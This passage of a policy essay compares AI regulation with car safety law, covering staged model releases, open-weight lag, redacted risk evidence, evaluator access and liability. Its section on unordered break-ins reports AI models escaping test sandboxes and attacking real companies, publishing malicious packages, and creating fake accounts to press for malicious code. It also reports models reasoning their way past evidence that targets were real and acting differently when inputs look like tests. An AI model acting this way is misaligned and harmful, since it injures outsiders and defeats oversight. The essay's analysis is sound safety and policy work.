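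Marginal risk can also grow after release. The framework's example is DeepSeek-R1, a model from early 2025. Its better reasoning made misuse more practical once somebody got past its safeguards, and users could train it further. A test on the day of release therefore gives an estimate closer to the minimum risk.

### GPT-2: nine months of caution

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. The full model had 1.5 billion weights and had learned from about eight million web pages to continue any text a user gave it. OpenAI feared people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others online and automate spam and phishing. It published a paper on the method but released the weights of only the smallest version, which had 124 million.

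OpenAI then released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, while outside researchers studied possible misuse. A group at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could train the model to write propaganda in their own style. Researchers at Cornell University found that readers considered the full model's text only slightly more credible than text from the version half its size. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95 percent of the full model's output. When OpenAI published the full model's weights, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

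Many researchers had mocked the delay as a publicity stunt. The delay also gave OpenAI less control than it seemed to, because the method was public. In August, two recent master's graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, trained and released a copy of the model using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

The absence of misuse while OpenAI delayed releasing GPT-2 could mean that the delay worked or that the model was harmless. It is more likely that the model was harmless, since no wave of abuse followed when the delay ended in November. Cheap machine-written spam and fake reviews did arrive later, with much stronger models. OpenAI had predicted the right kind of harm but expected it from the wrong model. The mistake did little harm because nobody urgently needed GPT-2, and a developer can correct this kind of mistake by publishing later.

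### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not offer it to the public. It gave selected organisations access to the model and up to $100 million in usage credits so that they could fix their software before attackers had anything similar. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, calls this a differential access programme.

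A sceptic quoted by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that outsiders could not evaluate Anthropic's model and that it was unclear what part humans had played in finding the flaws (Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*). Anthropic itself decided that the model was too dangerous to release, and it gained attention by saying so, as OpenAI had in 2019.

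*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, gathers the public evidence. It distinguishes between discovery, which means finding a flaw in a program, and exploitation, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. Anthropic's announcement had conflated the two skills.

The leap in exploitation was real. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests into one index and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of three to thirteen months. Some early doubts arose because testers had used a weaker, earlier version of the model, or tests on which several models already scored near the maximum.

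The evidence on discovering flaws is mixed. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262 percent above the average for 2025. But the organisations had also begun to spend far more on looking for flaws, and older models might have found many of the same ones. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, had already used other AI tools on it. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

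These findings support the restriction better than the sceptics expected. Attackers need skill at exploitation to turn a list of flaws into break-ins, although defenders can also use a working attack to confirm that a reported flaw is real. However, the leap is smaller on the marginal-risk test, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from the same month, was about three months ahead of the trend. A general release of Mythos Preview would therefore have added about four months of progress to what was becoming available anyway. That figure is rough because the two intervals overlap.

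The restriction lasted nine weeks in its strict form. According to the announcement *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic launched Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use on 9 June. Its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic could choose this option between full release and withholding only because it had kept the weights private.

Z.ai faced a similar choice with GLM-5.3. It presented the model on 14 August but withheld the weights, explaining that the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned and that its safeguards needed more work. It published the weights two weeks later (Cornelißen, *GLM-5.3*, 2026), which is a short time to fix safeguards. By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 on one test of exploiting flaws, up from 24.4 for the previous version. It was slightly better than Fable 5 at finding flaws on another test,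 but still worse at exploiting them.

### How much time withholding buys

When a company withholds a model, the public can't run an equally good one without restrictions until another developer publishes comparable weights. The lag of open-weight models behind closed ones therefore roughly measures the delay.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives the latest estimate for hacking skills. In October 2026 it rated GLM-5.3 the best open-weight model and put it six to seven months behind the closed models. A few months earlier, AISI had estimated a gap of four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, down from six to ten in most of 2025. AISI tested the models on 70 short tasks and on a simulated company network, where an attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The open-weight models trailed by more on the long attack than on the short tasks.

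Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones vary with the measure used. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in general ability in the first part of 2026. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 tests and finds a lag of four to six months when the questions are public and eight to ten months when they are private. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private tests are probably the better guide. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

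It would be natural to add six or seven months to April 2026 and conclude that open-weight models would match Mythos Preview by October or November. But Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend. If open-weight models follow the trend and not the leap, the two figures add up:

| Assumption | Time gained from April 2026 | Open-weight models catch up |
|---|---|---|
| They copy the leap at the usual distance | 6–7 months | October or November 2026 |
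| They follow the older trend | 13–14 months | May or June 2027 |
| The same, using the ends of Epoch AI's interval for the leap | 9–20 months | January to December 2027 |

The first assumption already looked too pessimistic by mid-October. Counting back from GLM-5.3's release in August puts it level with closed models from January or February, before Mythos Preview. AISI warns that its estimate cannot predict when open-weight models will repeat that spring's leaps, and the same caution applies to this calculation.

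Whether such a delay is useful depends on how fast defenders work. In the invented example about disclosure, slow owners took 240 days to install the patch. A lag of six or seven months (about 180 to 215 days) would end before they finished, while thirteen months would be more than enough. The backlog of reported but unfixed flaws suggests that many real defenders are even slower, and replacing weak cryptography across a government takes years.

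Attackers also do not need a model as strong as Mythos Preview to do damage. In late October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, before users received the update. This was possible because Firefox's developers publish such fixes in their source code before shipping them. Withholding the best models would not prevent such attacks, and Firefox's developers would have to close the gap between publishing a fix and delivering it.

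Hardware requirements delay amateurs somewhat. GLM-5.3's weights take up at least 217 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary graphics card can hold. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on home computers catch up within a year to what the best models could do. But criminals with money can rent larger machines immediately.

### Keeping evidence of risk secret

Companies keep secret not only what a model can do for its user but also evidence about how dangerous their models or plans are. Outside evaluators have begun to see this evidence, on condition that the company may redact parts before publication.

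METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, worked under several such arrangements in 2026. In March it reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its developer's work. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) also covers what Anthropic cut from the public version. OpenAI kept tighter control in June, when METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text of the evaluation, as METR (2026) disclosed at the top.

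In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, describing the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to say that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

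In an earlier case, Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was not false, but readers could not tell from it how close to two the company thought the figure was.

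Anthropic and OpenAI have since let evaluators work inside their offices. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. It therefore gives METR access like an employee's. A month later, OpenAI named METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire as assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

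| Assessor and company | Access | Limits on what it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with company equipment and internal tools | Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive findings |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with some unreleased models, training records and approved staff | OpenAI can ask for redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
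| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests | The same right to ask for redactions, and nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

The first row is based on EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The details of Apollo Research's staffing come from its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's redaction terms. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

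OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI answers that no standards for this work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. The objection matters because assessors who see only what the company selects can check the company's answers but are less likely to discover questions the company never asked.

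### Two justifications for secrecy

A working attack on a browser is dangerous to publish. A developer can justify withholding it by showing that it would help attackers more than defenders, the comparison Shevlane and Dafoe recommend. Most people lose nothing by not seeing the code, as long as they get the patch. The developer's judgement also deserves some trust, because it has little to gain from hiding the code.

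Customers, legislators and people who might be harmed need evidence of risk to decide whether to accept the danger. When a company hides that evidence, they lose a great deal and the company may gain, as General Motors did for years with its ignition switch. A company that withholds evidence because it is sensitive should therefore also have to show that publishing it would help somebody do harm, and that it has removed only the part that would. Somebody independent of the company then needs to see all the evidence and be free to tell the public how much the missing part matters.

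Much of the material contains both evidence of risk and dangerous details. A description of how AI speeds up Anthropic's research, for example, is evidence of risk, but it may also teach a rival how to do the same. Anthropic regards faster rivals as a danger, but they are also a commercial threat to it, and an outsider cannot tell from a redacted page which concern led the company to remove the text. Often the company can separate the evidence from the details. The estimate of "just below two" would have revealed nothing about method to a competitor, so the argument for protecting dangerous details does not justify withholding it.

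The current agreements partly meet these conditions. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce can all say publicly when redactions affect their conclusions, and Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI. But OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides on each request for more access. Transluce's complete findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, whereas anyone who owns a recalled car can see the record of the recall.

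## Features of general-purpose AI that the precedents lack

Developers cannot recall published model weights the way carmakers recall cars. People who doubt the old precedents usually add that a general-purpose model has no fixed function, improves quickly, can do harm without being told to, and might cause a single disaster far larger than any road accident. Each of these four differences matters only for rules that depended on the feature AI lacks, such as a fixed function.

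### Testing a product with no fixed function

Crash tests are useful partly because small changes in a crash have predictable effects. A fuel tank that survives an impact at 30 miles an hour will almost certainly survive one at 20. Someone testing a general-purpose model would like similar assurance that if it answers one question correctly, it will also correctly answer a slightly different one.

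Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, show how weak that assurance is. These Google researchers wrote 136 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. They added three close variants of each and put all 544 questions to 18 models, six times each. The five best models answered correctly 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try. The researchers calculated that, if these models tried all four versions of a question four times each, they would get every answer right for an average of 86 percent of questions.

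Part of the drop is arithmetic. If a model is right 97 percent of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will get sixteen answers in a row right only 61 percent of the time (0.97¹⁶). The real figure is higher because a model often fails the same question repeatedly. But failing one version of a question is a poor predictor of failing the others. When one of the twelve best models made any mistake on a set of four versions, it usually made mistakes on only one of them. In one set about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, and all 18 together made only 11 mistakes on the other three. A tester who used only one of those three would have seen almost no mistakes.

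Scores from a single try also understate differences between models. Claude Opus 5.5 was less than 7 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on one try, but 29 points behind when every answer had to be right.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so the 86 percent is not an estimate of everyday reliability. One person got about 91 percent of the original questions right, but nobody checked whether that person would stay right over sixteen tries. Logical deduction was the hardest category for people, but models almost always solved it. Models had more trouble counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people found easy. So a tester's own sense of difficulty is a poor guide to where a model will fail.

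These differences count against inferring from the car that a product is safe to use if it passes a broad official test. They are a much weaker objection to rules about a single named function. A regulator can still test whether an image editor undresses people in photographs, or whether a tool that reads X-rays misses tumours, because in both cases someone has specified what the product should or should not do.

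A sceptic can answer that crash tests also cover only a few speeds and angles, yet they helped to save lives. A regulator could also draw on the exam to fix the problem, by requiring many tries and many variants instead of one. Models are also getting more consistent. GPT-6 Astra scored 83 percent on the strict measure, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92 percent. This is a good answer where testers know which variants to try, but it is less reassuring about dangers that nobody has thought to test for.

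### Slow standards and fast models

Vehicle standards can take more than a decade, as the one for electronic stability control did. The delay probably led to more deaths, but it did not make the rule obsolete, because cars skidded for the same reasons in 2012 as in 1998.

AI developers change their products much faster, and the pace may be rising. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, summarises an eleven-week study in which METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the speed-up to help from AI. At double speed, an agency that spends three years writing a rule would face as much progress as six years used to bring.

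Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how METR analysed the tests, so the agency's three years could bring from about three to almost nine years of progress at the old pace. Including models from other companies lowers the estimate to 1.4 times. Epoch AI, which found an earlier acceleration that began around 2024, warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

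Regulators may also notice the change late. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that improves AI), Mowshowitz (2026) points out that someone looking only at released models could see one jump in the spring of 2026 and an otherwise unchanged pace. The acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models are included. Even a company's own warnings can come late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in November 2026, agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

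The speed of AI development undermines NHTSA's approach of waiting for accident data and then writing a detailed standard. It undermines detailed early rules just as much, since a fixed definition would go out of date sooner than the one in the Locomotive Act. Liability and incident-reporting duties hold up better because they don't describe the technology.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the best-known reply in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish between inventing new methods, building products and adopting them, and argue that AI changes society only as fast as people adopt it. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign buildings and working habits around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, which would give regulators time. The exam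 results lend them some support, since few organisations would leave important work unsupervised to a model that makes mistakes on one in seven sets of easy questions.

Their reply works well for harms that depend on wide adoption, such as unfair hiring decisions or bad medical advice. It works less well for harms that one user can cause with one capable model, such as breaking into computers. Slow adoption can make that danger worse, because the hospitals and companies that need to defend themselves are also slow to change. In 2026, some models also harmed outsiders during tests, before any customer was involved.

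### Break-ins that nobody ordered

A conduct rule can be enforced only against somebody who committed the forbidden act. In 2026, several AI companies and a government institute disclosed that models had attacked, or tried to attack, outsiders' real computer systems during tests. The tests were meant to measure hacking skill, so the testers had generally asked the models to break into something, but not into these systems.

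| Tester and model | What happened | Who was affected |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, several models | The models escaped an isolated test environment and reached live systems | Hugging Face |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs the model attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target | The company, which lost control of user data and had records deleted |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 | The model put a malicious package on a public software site for about an hour | 15 systems that installed it, including one at a security company |
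| Anthropic, an internal research model | The model searched about 9,000 targets, broke into one and later stopped | One company |
| Anthropic, an early Claude Opus 4.6 | The model broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task | Unnamed third parties |
| AISI, Claude Mythos 5 | The model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press for its acceptance | The project's maintainer, though no real-world harm followed |
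| Meta, one model | The model hacked another company | That company |

The tests went wrong for different reasons. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), OpenAI's models got out by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. Anthropic's models had an internet connection that the company and its testing partner thought was closed. Meta's model also got its connection through a partner's error, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). At AISI the connection was deliberate, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model affected real people or organisations in nine of the 43 runs.

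Computer crime laws in Britain and the United States punish people who intentionally get into a system without permission. These laws fit human hackers well, but they don't seem to apply to anyone in this case, because nobody at Anthropic or Meta meant to enter these systems and no court can punish a model.

In July Anthropic described its first three incidents as closer to an operational failure than to misbehaviour by the models. It noted that it had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, and that their written reasoning largely treated the real systems as part of the exercise. Anthropic withdrew that explanation in September after more thorough work. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and changed the evidence it saw. The model hardly changed its behaviour when there were clearer signs that the targets were real, and it stopped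 only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and partly to recklessness. Its pre-release checks had not found a problem this serious.

If the model's tendencies contributed to the incident along with the open connection, a rule requiring sealed test environments would not be enough, and the developer would also have to correct those tendencies. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for two newer models. So developers can reduce the tendency, although they have not removed it.

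A sceptic can fairly say that none of this is new to the law. Employers already answer for their staff, and the keeper of a dangerous animal can be liable even after taking care. The organisation that ran the test is known in every case in the table, so a legislature could make it pay without proof that anyone intended harm. This answers most of the objection, but punishing wrongdoers is still not enough, because these cases involved harm or a serious attempt at it without a human wrongdoer. Liability also depends on knowing who ran the model. If somebody runs an open-weight agent on an anonymous server, the victim may have nobody to sue.

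### Driverless cars and the missing driver

Traffic laws written for human drivers have already proved hard to apply to driverless cars. According to AutoSpies, a police officer in San Bruno, California, watched a driverless Waymo taxi make an illegal U-turn in September 2025 but could not issue a ticket. State law on moving violations applied to human drivers. By contrast, when a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in 2018, prosecutors could charge the person behind the wheel.

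California changed its rules in April 2026. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) explains that police can now send the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance when its car breaks a traffic law. The manufacturer has 72 hours to respond, the same time New York will give AI developers to report an incident. Wheelfront objects that the notice, unlike a ticket, carries no fine.

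The more serious threat is to the company's permit. The state's motor vehicle department can limit how many cars a company runs and where, how fast and in what weather they drive. It can also revoke the permit altogether. Covington (2026), a law firm, sets out what a manufacturer must do to get one:

1. Test the cars with a safety driver and then without one, for at least 100,000 miles in total for ordinary cars.
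2. Submit a safety case, which is a written argument that the system is safe, with evidence on at least 14 subjects.
3. Show that it can pay damages, through insurance or otherwise.
4. Apply again before making any of seven kinds of change, such as a new level of automation.

The department may refuse or revoke a permit if the cars pose an "unreasonable risk", but the rules do not define the phrase. That leaves companies uncertain, though it also spares the state from predicting every way a driverless car might fail.

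Jurisdictions differ in who they hold responsible for automated driving. A 2017 Texas law treats the owner of the driving system as the car's operator for the purposes of traffic law. German law makes a vehicle's keeper liable for injuries without proof of fault, and since 2021 it has required a human supervisor who can switch a driverless car off remotely. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes an authorised company, often the manufacturer, responsible for how the car drives. A person in the driver's seat cannot be prosecuted for its driving while the system is in control. The government planned to bring the whole Act into force in 2027.

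All four governments name a responsible party in advance, so no court has to decide whether software can be guilty. Lawmakers could do the same for AI agents. To cope with rapid change, they could also require a new review after particular changes to the product, as California's permits do.

Rules can be easier to enforce on robotaxis than on general-purpose AI. A robotaxi carries a number plate and belongs to a known fleet, and an officer can see it make an illegal U-turn. Someone who receives a fraudulent message from an AI agent may not know that a machine wrote it, or who was running it. California can also require a company to direct its cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes, but no developer could do this with copies of a model that other people run.

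### Calabresi's gift and a rarer disaster

Guido Calabresi asked his students how the car differs from a gift that a malevolent god offers in exchange for a thousand young lives a year. Futility Closet's *The Evil Deity* (2010) reprints the passage from his 1985 book, in which the gift can be anything the students like as long as it doesn't save lives, and cars kill some 55,000 people a year.

Calabresi's god takes the same number of lives every year, but annual road deaths in the United States have fallen. They were down to about 39,000 by 2024, although Americans drove far more than when Calabresi was writing. Lawmakers and engineers could reduce the number because the deaths were separate, frequent and recorded, so researchers could measure which safety devices worked.

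Suppose the god makes a different offer. Each year there is a 1-in-10,000 chance of a single disaster that kills ten million people, and otherwise nobody dies. The average is still a thousand deaths a year.

| | A thousand separate deaths a year | A 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of ten million deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Average deaths per year | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Chance that nobody dies in 50 years | None | 99.5 percent |
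| What people see if the danger is really ten times greater | 10,000 deaths in the first year | Probably nothing, with a 95 percent chance of 50 years without a disaster |

Someone who counts only average deaths should be indifferent between the two offers. Many people would prefer the second because they would probably never see anyone die of it. Others would reject it because ten million deaths at once could also destroy the hospitals, courts and governments that help survivors recover, so the real toll would be higher than the count.

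The larger change is that people can learn much less about the risk from experience. After fifty years without a disaster, a statistician could rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only a yearly chance above about 6 percent. A 6 percent chance would mean an average of 600,000 deaths a year, six hundred times what the god promised. Nobody could test a safeguard by counting deaths either, because the first disaster would take 10,000 years on average. Compensation would also fail, because those responsible could not pay for the harm, just as a company with $20 million cannot pay for a billion-dollar accident.

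The history of the car therefore gives little reason to think that society can deal with all of AI's dangers after they appear. It is still a fair guide to harms that are frequent and separate, such as fraud, faulty advice and fake images, where courts and regulators can count cases and adjust the rules.

Sceptics object that nobody has measured the chance of an AI catastrophe, and that anyone can justify any restriction by inventing a small probability and a huge death toll. They are right about invented numbers, and the numbers in the table are invented too. But the lack of evidence also counts against anyone who says the chance is negligible, because we would expect years without a disaster from a fairly dangerous technology as well as from a safe one.

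Sceptics make a stronger point when they note that engineers do not have to wait for a disaster. They can study near misses and run experiments, as the Franklin Institute did when it burst boilers in a quarry. The break-ins of 2026 are such near misses, and some companies have published a lot about them. But people can learn from a near miss only if somebody notices it. Two of the three organisations in Anthropic's July report had not detected the intrusion when Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third. The company's first search, of about 141,000 test runs, missed the fourth incident because it overlooked a group of transcripts. The company later searched some 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

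A model may act differently when its input looks like a test, so experiments on models have a weakness that the boiler tests did not. A boiler bursts at about the same pressure in a quarry as on a river. When Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 incident with newer models, they took harmful actions only after correctly describing their surroundings as simulated. The company is therefore cautious about applying the results to the real world.
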